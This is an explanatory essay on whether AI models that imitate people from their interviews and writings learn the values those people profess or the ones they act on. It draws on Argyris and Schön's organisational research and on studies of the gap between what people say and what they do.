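# Do models that imitate people from their public statements learn espoused or operative values?

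## What people say they value, what they act on, and what an imitating model sees

An imitation model is a language model prompted or trained to respond as a particular person or kind of person would. Language models learn from very large bodies of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text they receive. They can do this in almost anyone's voice, so researchers and companies use them as stand-ins for survey respondents, customers, novelists and chief executives. A model of one real person, built from detailed data about them, is usually called a digital twin. Most of that data is what people say about themselves, and people do not always act as they say. Such a model may therefore predict a person's decisions, or it may only predict how the person would describe them.

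Suppose a manager often gives interviews, and in every one she says that she welcomes dissent, wants bad news early, and would rather lose an argument than make a bad decision. Over the same years she has filled a dozen senior posts. Whenever only one of two comparable candidates had argued against her plans in meetings, she promoted the other. An engineer now builds a model of her from the interviews and asks it to choose between two such candidates.

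Companies already build models like this. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications. His more than 1,000 employees can now talk through ideas with it before bringing them to him. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) describes an early-stage project to train an animated Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, tone, publicly available statements and recent thinking on strategy. In the manager's division, an employee with an objection could rehearse it on the model first. If the model responds favorably and the manager later holds the objection against the employee, the employee has been harmed by relying on a model that accurately copied the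 manager's interviews.

### Espoused, operative and endorsed values

The manager's *espoused values* are the ones she says guide her conduct, and she may sincerely believe they do. They include candour, openness and a wish to hear the other side. Her *operative values* are the priorities that best explain her choices when something is at stake. Judging by the dozen promotions, she gives a good deal of weight to public agreement. Her *endorsed values* are the ones she would stand by after informed reflection, which in her case would mean reviewing the promotion record with someone who knew the candidates.

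Observers have to infer operative values from behaviour, and they can infer the wrong ones. The dissenters the manager passed over may also have missed deadlines or treated junior colleagues badly, in which case some other priority would fit her dozen choices just as well. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes the general problem, which computer scientists call degeneracy. Any observed behaviour would perfectly serve many different sets of goals. The claim about the manager is therefore reliable only to the extent that the candidates she chose and the ones she passed over were alike in other respects.

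A director who says she values dissent may pass over people who disagree with her without lying to anyone. When an interviewer asks about dissent in general, she thinks of the engineer who once talked her out of a bad acquisition. The promotion committee instead asks who is ready, who has judgement and whom the other directors can work with, and someone who has opposed her four times that year comes to mind as difficult. She believes her reason for each decision, and no single decision looks to her like a penalty for disagreeing. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris (1991) argues that people are generally unaware of this contradiction between what they say they act on and what they actually act on. He and Donald Schön called the first the espoused theory and the second the theory-in-use.

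If she reflected on her record, she might be dismayed and resolve to promote the next person who argues with her, in which case her endorsed values would match what she says in interviews. She might instead decide that a division needs a united front and that she should stop telling journalists otherwise. Or she might conclude that she wants fierce argument in private and none in front of clients, which isn't what she has been saying or quite what she has been doing.

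### How an imitation model is made

The easiest method is a persona prompt, a description of the person that the builder places in the model's instructions. For one version of their simulations, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked people to write a brief paragraph about their background, personality and demographic details. The manager's paragraph might describe a division head who trained as an engineer, is direct and welcomes dissent. The model gets a handful of traits from this and fills in the rest from patterns in its training text about people who fit the description. A persona that people write for themselves also concentrates their espoused values, because they choose the few words they want others to know them by.

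Some builders supply far more than a paragraph. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) prints the instructions for a set of consumer twins. Each twin gets the same opening text, followed by either a demographic section alone or a full profile, which adds the person's survey answers, verbatim remarks and scores on scales of individual differences. The instructions tell the model to treat this material as "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". That is sensible, but the manager's interviews would make it hard to do, because speaking is the only behaviour they record.

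A second method puts a whole transcript in the prompt, as Park and colleagues did with two-hour interviews of about 6,500 words each, and instructs the model to imitate the speaker. A transcript keeps many of the anecdotes, hesitations and inconsistent remarks that a summary drops. If the manager, while praising openness, mentions a brilliant engineer who never learned to get behind a decision, the model has some evidence of what she acts on. It still lacks anything nobody asked about, anything she hasn't noticed about herself, and the views of the people she passed over. Public interviews probably reveal less than research interviews, because journalists ask a prominent person the same questions repeatedly and forty transcripts may all contain the same polished answer.

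With either kind of prompt, the builder adds text for the model to read but leaves the model unchanged, so it keeps all the habits it learned in earlier training.

Fine-tuning does change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, because the builder continues training it on text by the person. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an early case, in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the papers and other writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) sets out the procedure for interview transcripts step by step. Each training example has an input x = (q, m), where q is the interviewer's question and m is background such as the speaker's age, the date and the topic. The target y is the person's answer, with added marks for the timing of the speech.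 Training raises p(y | x), the probability that the model assigns to that answer given x. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) uses a similar setup for the books of living authors. The input is a description of a passage's content and a request for the author's style and voice, and the target is the passage itself.

This procedure corrects the model only when it assigns a low probability to words the manager spoke. No training example pairs a shortlist for promotion with the person she chose, so training doesn't correct wrong predictions about whom she promotes. If she told forty interviewers that she welcomes dissent, the parameters that best fit the data will reproduce a manager who welcomes dissent.

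Fine-tuning can also be a poor way to store facts. A small model has limited room for the details of a life, which *InterviewSim* (2026) contrasts with putting interview excerpts in the prompt, where the model has the details directly. A model fine-tuned on the manager's interviews might pick up her turns of phrase but lose the story about the engineer who never got behind a decision, which was the best clue in the record.

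*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs fully captures a person. In the manager's case, most of what is lost is her behavior, because the model receives her account of her decisions but not the decisions themselves. The engineer could in principle add the promotion record to a prompt or a training set, but it is in a confidential personnel file, while the interviews are easy to find online.

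### What she would say and what she would do

A user can ask the finished model how the manager would answer a journalist's question about disagreement in her team, or which of two candidates with equal records she would promote if one had opposed her reorganisation in front of the board. The interviews more or less contain the answer to the first question, but not to the second.

*TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins, includes a task in which a model receives a social media user's past replies, along with the messages that prompted them, and must write the user's reply to a new message. Both the evidence and the prediction are statements. To predict promotions from interviews, a model must also estimate how this particular woman's words relate to her conduct. The interviews are a poor source for that estimate because she does not know the relation herself.

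The two questions are easy to confuse because the model answers both in words. If a user asks the model, in the manager's voice, which candidate "I" would promote, the output may be a prediction of what she would tell an audience that asked her, and she might well name the dissenter. A user can instead address the model as an outside reader of the interviews and ask whom she will actually promote. That wording allows the answer to differ from her description of herself but does not guarantee that it will.

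A researcher can make the same mistake when scoring the model. If the researcher compares the model's answers with the manager's questionnaire, a model that has copied her espoused values exactly will get full marks. To find the error, the researcher needs to know whom she promoted, or what she did in some other case where she had to give something up.

### Three possible answers

One possibility is that the model learns the stated values. It would then pick the dissenter and perhaps explain the choice in the manager's own phrases. This is the most obvious result to expect, given what the engineer gave it.

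Another possibility is that the model recovers the operative values and picks the quieter candidate. The interviews may hold enough clues: whom she praises by name, what she means by loyalty, which departures she regrets. The model can also draw on general knowledge, since accounts of bosses who ask for argument and dislike getting it are not rare. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, reports that the interview-based simulations use the psychology and social science embedded in the model as well as the interview script. But a model that predicts from general knowledge that every manager prefers agreeable subordinates would be correct in this case without having learned anything about her from the forty interviews.

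The remaining possibility is that the model reproduces neither set of values and behaves as it would without a persona. Companies train chat models to be helpful assistants, and such a model might weigh the two candidates as it would for any user who wanted advice, whatever the interviews contain. Park and colleagues check for this with a generic simulation that has no information about the person. If a personalised model agrees with the generic one more often than with the person it represents, the personal data have had little effect on its answers.

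An observer cannot tell from this manager's case alone which of these has happened. An assistant's default may well lean towards openness, in which case a vote for the dissenter would fit both her stated values and the default. It helps to imagine a second manager with the opposite pattern, who tells every interviewer that he wants a united team and no public quarrels but promotes the people who argue with him.

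| What the model does | Pick for the manager who praises dissent and passes over dissenters | Pick for the manager who praises unity and promotes dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the stated values | The dissenter | The agreeable candidate |
| Recovers the operative values | The agreeable candidate | The dissenter |
| Falls back on its default | The same type of candidate as for the other manager | The same type of candidate as for the other manager |

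A model that applies one theory of managers to everybody would also make the same choice for both, so this comparison would detect it even if the theory is a good one. A real model could fall into different rows for different kinds of decision. It could follow a person's stated values on questions of opinion and its own default on questions of money, so the three possibilities have to be tested separately for each kind.

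### Why the answer matters for value specification

Value specification means deciding which values an AI system should act on and putting them into a form it can use. People's own words are an obvious source. Suppose the manager's firm uses the system that the engineer built from her interviews to decide its first round of promotions. If the model learned her stated values, it will promote dissenters, and she will find out whether she really wants that. If it learned her operative values, it will pass dissenters over, and her praise of openness will help hide this. If it fell back on its default, the promotions will go out under her name but reflect choices that the model's developer made in training.

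Models could instead learn values from people's behaviour. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares stated preferences, which people tell an AI agent, with revealed preferences, which the agent infers from their choices. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers who train chat models on human preferences already rely on the theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer values from behaviour. The theory applies only loosely to this training, because a rater who clicks on the better of two replies has far less at stake than a manager choosing her deputy.

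Better data on behaviour would not settle the matter either. Gabriel distinguishes expressed intentions, revealed preferences and informed preferences, which correspond roughly to what the manager says, what she does and what she would stand by. He argues that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what an AI system ought to do, since people could be mistaken. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, note that preferences rest on a person's current understanding of the options. A manager who has never worked with an outspoken deputy may prefer the quieter candidate for that reason alone, and might choose differently after working with one for a year.

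## Espoused theories and theories-in-use in organisations

Chris Argyris, a psychologist who taught at Yale and then Harvard, and Donald Schön, a philosopher at MIT, developed an explanation for people like the manager in two books, *Theory in Practice* (1974) and *Organizational Learning* (1978). They assume that people design their actions, usually without noticing, and call the design a *theory of action*. In *Organizational Learning II*, Argyris and Schön (1996) write it as a rule: to produce consequence C in situation S, do A. The rule depends on the values that make C worth having and the assumptions that make A look like a way to get it.

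The espoused theory and the theory-in-use are both rules of this kind. When an engineer attacks the manager's plan in a meeting, her espoused theory might be that she should hear him out to get a better plan. Her theory-in-use might be that she should thank him and promote somebody else to keep the division united. In *Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning*, Anderson retells Argyris's case of a management consultant who said that when he disagreed with a client, he would state his understanding of the disagreement and then agree with the client on what data would resolve it. In a tape recording, he instead pressed his own view and dismissed the client's.

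A person's operative values are the values in their theory-in-use, but the theory also includes assumptions, which can mislead an observer. The manager may want dissent as much as she says but wrongly believe that argumentative people can't run a department. Argyris and Schön treat any theory-in-use that an observer proposes as only a hypothesis.

*Governing variables* are the things a person tries to keep within a tolerable range. *Action strategies* are the moves they use to keep them there, and each move has consequences, some unintended. Anderson's example is a woman who wants to suppress conflict and to look competent. In a heated meeting she says as little as possible. The argument dies down and she has said nothing foolish, but the quarrel is unresolved and will probably return. Next time she might scold the others for wasting time, which is a new strategy for the same two governing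 variables. Argyris and Schön call this *single-loop learning* and compare it to a thermostat switching the heating on and off. In *double-loop learning* she would ask whether she needs to suppress conflict, which is more like changing the thermostat's setting.

### Model I, Model II and defensive routines

Argyris believed that espoused theories vary widely between people but that theories-in-use hardly vary at all. He argued that when an issue is embarrassing or threatening, almost everyone acts on a set of rules that he and Schön called Model I. They taught an alternative, Model II, which he said most people already espouse.

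| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Governing variables | Achieve the goal as one has defined it oneself; win and do not lose; suppress negative feelings; be rational | Valid information; free and informed choice; internal commitment to the choice |
| Action strategies | Control the task and the setting alone; protect oneself and others without consulting them | Argue for a position and invite others to test it; share control; keep face-saving to a minimum |
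| Consequences | Defensiveness, mistrust and little public testing of assumptions, so mostly single-loop learning | Less defensiveness and more open testing, so double-loop learning becomes more likely |

Model II is not the opposite of Model I. As Anderson points out, a manager who gives up all control has still decided alone who will have it. A listener also cannot recognise Model II from the wording. In *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, Argyris (1982) warns that executives can learn to advocate and inquire in the recommended way while still trying to win, and that their colleagues will then see the new phrases as a trick. Anyone who studies a person's language, or trains an AI model on it, faces the same ambiguity.

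Argyris and Schön think colleagues often notice when people depart from their own principles, but that *defensive routines* keep them quiet. A defensive routine is any action or policy that spares people embarrassment or threat and, in doing so, stops them from finding out what caused it. Their standard example is the mixed message. A chief executive tells his subordinates to be innovative and take risks, but also to keep out of trouble. He acts as if the two instructions were consistent, and nobody can discuss the contradiction or the fact that it is off limits. Asking which instruction he means risks trouble, so subordinates have a reason to stay silent, and their silence helps the routine continue.

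Attempts to get round a defensive routine can strengthen it. Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, describes the head of a large American corporation who wanted honest feedback from his immediate subordinates. He occasionally asked an executive they all trusted to chair a meeting and pass on their views without breaking confidences. The arrangement was based on the assumption that they could not be candid with him, which he never tested with them.

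A meeting at an electronics firm shows how much a record of what people say can leave out. The chief executive had told the chief information officer to cut costs and improve service, and he asked his staff for a plan. They replied that the other managers didn't know what they wanted and that planning was pointless. The chief information officer stayed calm and kept talking about planning, but privately thought the staff were behaving like babies. When the researchers later asked the staff to guess his private thoughts, some used almost the same words as he had. They had kept quiet because speaking up would have made things worse.

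### The two-column case

An interviewer can't learn a person's theory-in-use by asking for it, because the person would answer with the espoused one. Dick and Dalmau, in *Argyris and Schön*, compare identifying a theory-in-use to inferring the principles of grammar from speech. Argyris and Schön prefer to record real meetings about matters that people care about, and they expect questionnaires and structured interviews to yield only espoused theories. A person who explains an action afterwards may have forgotten her reasoning, or may revise it to suit her present interests. She may also say what she thinks the questioner expects, or describe what she did as favourably as she can.

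For seminars they devised a written exercise. The participant picks an important problem at work and describes the steps that he took or plans to take. He then divides the next few pages down the middle. On the right he writes the conversation, as well as he can remember or foresee it, and on the left whatever he thought or felt and did not say. One chief executive, whose firm was in serious financial trouble, had been urging his immediate subordinates to call a spade a spade with their own staff. His case concerned a talk about cost estimates. In outline, his side of it ran like this:

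| What he thought | What he said |
|---|---|
| He hoped they would cooperate and feared they would not | He was sure the two of them shared the same goals |
| Something was wrong with the man, who was missing the main point | Some costs could come down, but a very large problem would remain |
| The man was refusing ownership and trying to make him responsible | They would have to use these estimates, because that was the reality |

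If an interviewer had asked this man about his approach, he would have said he spoke plainly. The exercise instead made him write the conversation line by line, and nearly all the plain speaking ended up in the left-hand column. A tape of the real meeting would have recorded what he said more accurately but missed what he held back.

He may have misremembered the meeting. Argyris tells readers not to worry about that, because if the theory is correct, a person can only write dialogue that fits his theory-in-use. This defence is circular, since it assumes what the exercise is supposed to reveal. The 1996 book is more careful. It says the case shows what the person wrote and supports an inference about the theory-in-use in that piece of writing, but whether the inference holds elsewhere is a separate question. A better defence is that vanity should lead a man who preaches candour to write candid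 lines if he is free to invent them, yet this man's lines were not candid.

The layout biases the result, though, because a column for unspoken thoughts prompts the writer to supply some. Every case will therefore contain some concealment, which alone is weak evidence of a mismatch. The evidence is stronger if the writer concealed the kind of thing he says people should discuss openly.

### How good is the evidence?

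In another exercise, Argyris collected executives' advice and their conduct in the same session. The executives read a few sentences in which Y, a senior executive, tells X, an older officer, that his performance is below standard. They judged how well Y had done, gave him advice, and then wrote out how they would tell him their views in conversation. Fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation found Y blunt and insensitive, and advised him to listen more and not to pass judgement on X. In their own scripts, five told Y more or less outright that he had failed, and the other ten asked leading questions meant to get him to see his mistakes. On Argyris's reading, all fifteen treated Y the way they had told him not to treat X. He reports the same result from 27 groups with just under 1,000 members in all.

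The officers' reaction gives some support to Argyris's claim that people are unaware of the mismatch, especially while they are producing it. They were surprised, and a few denied the inconsistency until their colleagues overruled them. But one then objected that none of them would really say to Y what they had written, and another added that they were too smart for that. People who talk like this know that they censor themselves, as does anyone who can fill in a left-hand column. The officers seem to have missed the narrower point that their handling of Y broke the rules they had just laid down for him.

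To code a theory-in-use, a researcher has to infer values from words. Argyris calls the steps a *ladder of inference*. The lowest rung is the recorded words, such as Y's remark that X's performance is not up to standard. The second is the meaning that any member of the culture would take from them, that the performance is unacceptable. The third is the meaning that a listener imposes, for instance that Y is insensitive, and the top rung is the researcher's own concepts. Coders count how often speakers in a transcript evaluate others or attribute motives to them, and note whether the speaker gave evidence and invited a challenge. Argyris and Schön check whether different observers score alike, and they predict what the behaviour will lead to. Argyris used recorded sessions at a consulting firm, whose directors had asked for his help, to measure the directors' shift from Model I towards Model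 II.

Counts like these are fairly concrete, and other people can repeat them. The last step, inferring a governing variable from the counts, is much less secure. Someone who asks leading questions may want to stay in control, but he may also be shy, or fond of the person he is questioning. Two coders who share Argyris's concepts could agree on every line and both be wrong about the motive. The damage to Y in the exercise was also hypothetical, because the reactions set beside the officers' words were guesses about what Y could have thought.

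Argyris and Schön report similar findings from nearly 6,000 people around the world, and say that close to 99 per cent of those they studied use Model I in threatening or embarrassing situations. Much of this evidence comes from executive classes and workshops, where the teacher had often also developed the theory and analysed the results. Anderson, whose account dates from a 1994 thesis, knew of nobody other than Argyris who had tested the predictions. *Chris Argyris*, an online reference article, attributes the vast majority of the research on the two models to him or his associates. A category that includes 99 people out of 100 may also be too broad to measure much. In the exercise with Y, it covered both the officers who told him bluntly that he had failed and those who only hinted at it.

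Argyris and Schön's framework is widely cited but lacks independent tests. Lipshitz, in *Chic, Mystique, and Misconception*, examined references to their work and found that writers often cite it to support an argument without following or criticising it. *The Interpersonal Challenges of Instructional Leadership* (Le Fevre and Robinson, 2015) is an exception. It partially replicated an earlier study that had used the framework, this time on school principals' difficult conversations with parents and teachers. Le Fevre and Robinson start from the observation that principals tend to tolerate, or work around, poor performance by staff. Such studies show that researchers elsewhere can apply the framework, but not whether a rival framework would explain the same conversations better.

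A more awkward problem is how to interpret people's rejection of the diagnosis. Dick and Dalmau recall a workshop at which school principals willingly described a failing common among principals and admitted that they shared it. When the workshop leaders suggested that the values behind it often included winning and avoiding honest confrontation, there was a near riot. Dick and Dalmau take the uproar as an example of the defensiveness that the theory describes. It may have been, but the principals may also have known their own motives better than the leaders did. Argyris criticised his executives for taking everything Y said in his own defence as proof that they were right about him. A researcher who counts each denial as defensiveness is doing the same. A fairer test would be to predict from someone's coded cases what he will do in his next recorded meeting.

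The assumption that nearly everyone espouses Model II is doubtful too. Anderson notes that Argyris gives no reason for thinking so, and finds it more plausible that people espouse a mixture, since most will readily admit that they want to win at least some of the time. The gap between statement and conduct could be small for a trial lawyer who admits this.

The recordings and written cases support the more modest claim that in tense conversations, many competent people do what they advise others not to do, and are surprised when someone shows them. But this evidence covers only conversations, so it can't show whether the way a manager talks to an outspoken engineer also predicts whom she promotes.

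### Values on the wall

Argyris and Schön find an organisation's espoused theories in its policy statements, organisation charts and job descriptions, which often fail to match what members do. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, drew a similar distinction in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), which divides culture into three levels. The surface level consists of artefacts, which are whatever a visitor can see and hear, such as the layout of the offices or the way people address each other. The second level is the organisation's espoused values, and the deepest is its basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely mention them. If a firm's posters praised teamwork but its bonuses all went to individuals, Schein would look for an assumption that explains both, perhaps that good work is always one person's doing. His method relies on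 close acquaintance with particular companies, and it doesn't measure how common such mismatches are.

In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2015) read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that about 85 per cent had a section on the principles that should guide employees. Innovation was the most popular value, followed by integrity and respect. Whether a company advertised a given value had no clear relation to its performance. They then used a survey in which employees rated how far management's actions matched its words, and how honest and ethical it was. Companies with higher ratings tended to be more profitable and to have higher market valuations. Firms choose to take part in this survey, and employees may think better of their bosses when business is good, so the result does not establish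 that integrity improves performance. It does suggest that the employees' answers contain information that the web pages lack.

*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull, 2020) compares the official values of several hundred large companies with anonymous employee reviews on the job site Glassdoor. The researchers used software to detect which values each review discussed and how favourably. They found no correlation between the values a company stressed in public and how well its employees thought it lived up to them.

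A correlation of about zero could arise because some firms advertise what they already do well and others advertise what they hope to improve, so it does not show that every company fails to practise the values it lists. But an outsider who wants to know which of two companies treats people with respect learns almost nothing from finding the word on one of their websites. Both studies also measure practice through employees' reports. Employees are closer to the decisions and have less reason to flatter the company, but their reports are still statements, and neither study observed a company making a choice.

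### Training on interviews and on work transcripts

If a model built from the manager's interviews has learned what she espouses, a user who asks it how to handle an outspoken subordinate should get good Model II advice about listening and not prejudging, much as Y did from the officers. But the interviews also show a little of her conduct. When a journalist asks why three directors left in a year, she has to deal with an embarrassing question on the spot. If she changes the subject or gives a mixed message, she shows a little of her theory-in-use. Such moments will be rare in forty interviews, and ordinary training gives them no special weight.

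Transcripts of her meetings would give the model many more examples of what she does under pressure. It should learn to open a disagreement by saying that everyone surely shares the same goals, and it should predict her words in the next hard meeting much better than the interview model could. But it would learn only from the right-hand column. The chief executive with the cost estimates sounded cooperative, but his unspoken view that the other man was dodging responsibility is probably a better guide to how he would later treat the man. Written appraisals would not necessarily reveal such views either. Argyris and Schön describe a factory with performance-related pay where supervisors softened their criticism to avoid complaints, so ratings drifted upwards. A model that learned from those ratings would overestimate how highly the supervisors thought of their workers.

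People can sometimes infer unspoken views. The information officer's staff guessed his almost word for word, but they had watched his face and knew how he had treated them before. A transcript preserves only part of that evidence.

Argyris believed that theories-in-use hardly vary from person to person. If he was right, a model given only a general description of Model I should predict how the manager will handle an embarrassing meeting as well as a model given data about her. An engineer could test this by giving one model the description and another her transcripts, then comparing how well they predict what she does, though not how she words it, in meetings that neither has seen. If the model with the transcripts predicts better, people differ more in their theories-in-use than Argyris thought.

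## How far people's statements predict their choices

Argyris and Schön's evidence came from difficult conversations at work. Economists and social psychologists have measured the *say-do gap*, the difference between what people say they do or would do and what they actually do, in many other settings, from charity appeals to cancer screening. The size of the gap matters for imitation models because a model built from statements can use only the information about choices that those statements contain.

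People's choices can differ from their statements consistently or unpredictably. If everyone gives a charity half of what they promised, every promise is wrong, but a researcher who has noticed the pattern can predict each gift by halving the promise. If people who promise £20 instead give anything from nothing to £40, the average gift may still match the average promise, but nobody could predict one person's gift from what she said. Economists have mostly measured the consistent error and psychologists the unpredictable one, which is more serious for a model of a particular person.

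### Imagined and real payments

Economists often want to know what people would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. They can ask, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they state. To check the answers, they make the same offer to a comparable group who must pay, and they call any excess of the hypothetical payments over the real ones *hypothetical bias*.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of imagined to real payment of only 1.35, based on 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The choice of average probably explains part of the difference,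 because a few studies report enormous ratios, which raise a mean a great deal but barely move a median. Later reviews also differ. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 462 observations from 87 studies and puts the overstatement at a factor of two, while *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pools 159 comparisons and puts it at 3.2.

The bias is smaller for ordinary consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, analysed 77 studies and put it at about 21 per cent. People know roughly what they pay for shampoo, but few have ever paid for a share in a cleaner river, and offering to do so also sounds public-spirited. List and Gallet found less exaggeration for private goods than for public ones, although Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence of that difference.

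Almost all of these experiments use one group for the imagined payments and another for the real ones. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* notes that researchers have rarely compared the two for the same person. The ratios therefore show how much people exaggerate on average, but not whether the people who say they would pay the most actually pay the most.

Researchers can shrink the average gap between imagined and real spending. They can warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate, a method called cheap talk, or stress that honest answers are important and valuable to the study. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, a meta-analysis by the economists Penn and Hu found that the second method cut the gap by 95 per cent. But a request that makes everybody lower their answer can close the average gap without revealing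 any more about who will pay. Magazine interviewers don't make such requests, and a manager can praise dissent in an interview knowing that her answer will not decide a promotion.

### Attitudes, intentions and later behaviour

In the early 1930s, when many white Americans were openly hostile to Chinese people, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. He reports in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) that they stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months later he wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept Chinese guests. More than nine in ten of those who replied said they would not.

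Here the real choice was kinder than the stated one. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the receptionist. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the receptionist met two pleasant, well-dressed people with a white professor.

Later psychologists measured attitude and behaviour in the same individuals and calculated the correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means the attitude doesn't help predict the behaviour, and 1 means it predicts the behaviour perfectly. MeasuringU's *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?* reports that Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies in the late 1960s and found correlations that rarely exceeded 0.30. He concluded that attitudes probably had little or nothing to do with actions.

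Larger reviews have been less pessimistic about how well attitudes predict behavior. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies, and *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) combined 797. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, pooled several earlier meta-analyses and also covered intentions, which are decisions to do a particular thing, such as exercising five times a week. An intention should predict behavior better than an attitude because a person can approve of exercise without planning to do any. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a 2016 review by Sheeran and Webb, cites Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of ten meta-analyses on this point.

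| What people reported | Review | Studies | Correlation with behaviour | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Kraus | 88 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Attitude, at average social pressure and difficulty | *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* | 797 | 0.41 | 63% |
| Attitude | Conner and Norman | 426 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Intention | Sheeran's synthesis, in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* | 422 | 0.53 | 68% |
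| Intention | Conner and Norman | 465 | 0.42 | 64% |

The last column uses each correlation to estimate how often, of two people chosen at random, the one with the more favourable attitude or the stronger intention will do more of the thing in question. Guessing would be right half the time. The percentages assume that both measures follow a bell curve. Predictions based on people's intentions are clearly better than guessing, but they are still wrong about one time in three.

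None of these figures is a firm upper limit on how well a model could predict choices from statements. They come mostly from short questionnaires, and measurement error lowers correlations. A model that reads forty interviews has far more information than a single rating on a seven-point scale provides. But extra statements help only if they contain something new, so forty versions of the same polished answer would be no more useful than one.

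People also tend to intend what they already do. Conner and Norman report that controlling for past behaviour reduces the correlation with later behaviour from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions and from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes. A person's statements therefore still help predict her choices when her past behaviour is known, but considerably less.

A correlation can't show that the intention caused the behaviour. To test that, researchers have to strengthen some people's intentions and then observe what they do. Webb and Sheeran combined 47 such experiments in 2006. Conner and Norman report that the average experiment raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, so behaviour changed a little over half as much as intentions did. Much of this research concerns exercise, diet and other health habits, and the ratio could easily be different for promotions.

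For exercise, at least, people's stated intentions predict inactivity much more reliably than activity. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis in which 47.6 per cent of people who intended to be active failed to follow through, while very few of those without the intention became active anyway.

### Imagined and real moral choices

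FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 volunteers £20 each and told them that a stranger in a nearby room was about to receive a series of painful electric shocks. In each of twenty rounds, a volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. A random multiplier could raise any money left at the end to as much as £200. After each choice, the volunteer watched a video of the stranger's hand. The stranger was an accomplice and the video was a recording. The researchers excluded anyone who seriously doubted the set-up.

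These volunteers all kept some money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and predicted that they would keep £1.53 on average. Only 7 per cent said they would keep anything. The researchers also asked 88 people to compare the two situations, and 74 per cent wrongly predicted that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

Part of this difference may come from the wording. The short description in effect offered a choice between paying for the stranger's safety and keeping the money. The real task split that decision into twenty small ones, and it is easier to hold back a few pence each time than to abandon somebody outright. The second half of the study fits this explanation. Volunteers who went through all twenty rounds, met the stranger and felt a sample shock kept about as much as those who had played for real, even though they knew that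 the money and the shocks were imaginary. Less detailed versions gave results in between. The groups were small, with only 15 people in the most realistic version, but the pattern suggests that people can predict their own selfishness fairly well if the question puts them close enough to the situation. A journalist's question to a manager about dissent is much more like the short description.

Real choices are not always more selfish than hypothetical ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets showed 192 students two cages and a timer. When the timer ran out, five mice in one cage would get a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only imagined the scene and were twice as likely to leave the button alone. Measured by the number of animals spared, the real choices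 were kinder. In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggests that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they never have to live with the result.

The students who faced the real cages had also answered ten written dilemmas a week or two earlier, and those answers did not predict who pressed the button. This is weak evidence that moral statements are useless, because the written dilemmas were trolley problems about sacrificing one human life to save several, and a student may reasonably think differently about a nonlethal shock to a mouse. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that earlier studies had already compared imagined and real dilemmas, and that Bostyn and colleagues had changed both the victims and the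 harm.

In a later experiment with people, 438 participants had to either let two people receive a real electric shock or shock a third person instead, according to *Beyond Hypotheticals*. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, another account of the work, reports that answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. Each participant faced the same decision again moments later, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Since even a real choice would have mispredicted the next one for about a third of participants, a questionnaire should not be expected to do better.

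In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould found another case in which people behaved better than predicted. They gave students a maths test on a computer and told them that, because of a software glitch, pressing the space bar would reveal the correct answer. These students cheated less than others who only read a description of the test expected to. The test-takers were also more physically aroused, and the researchers think that people underestimate how strongly they will feel when the temptation is real.

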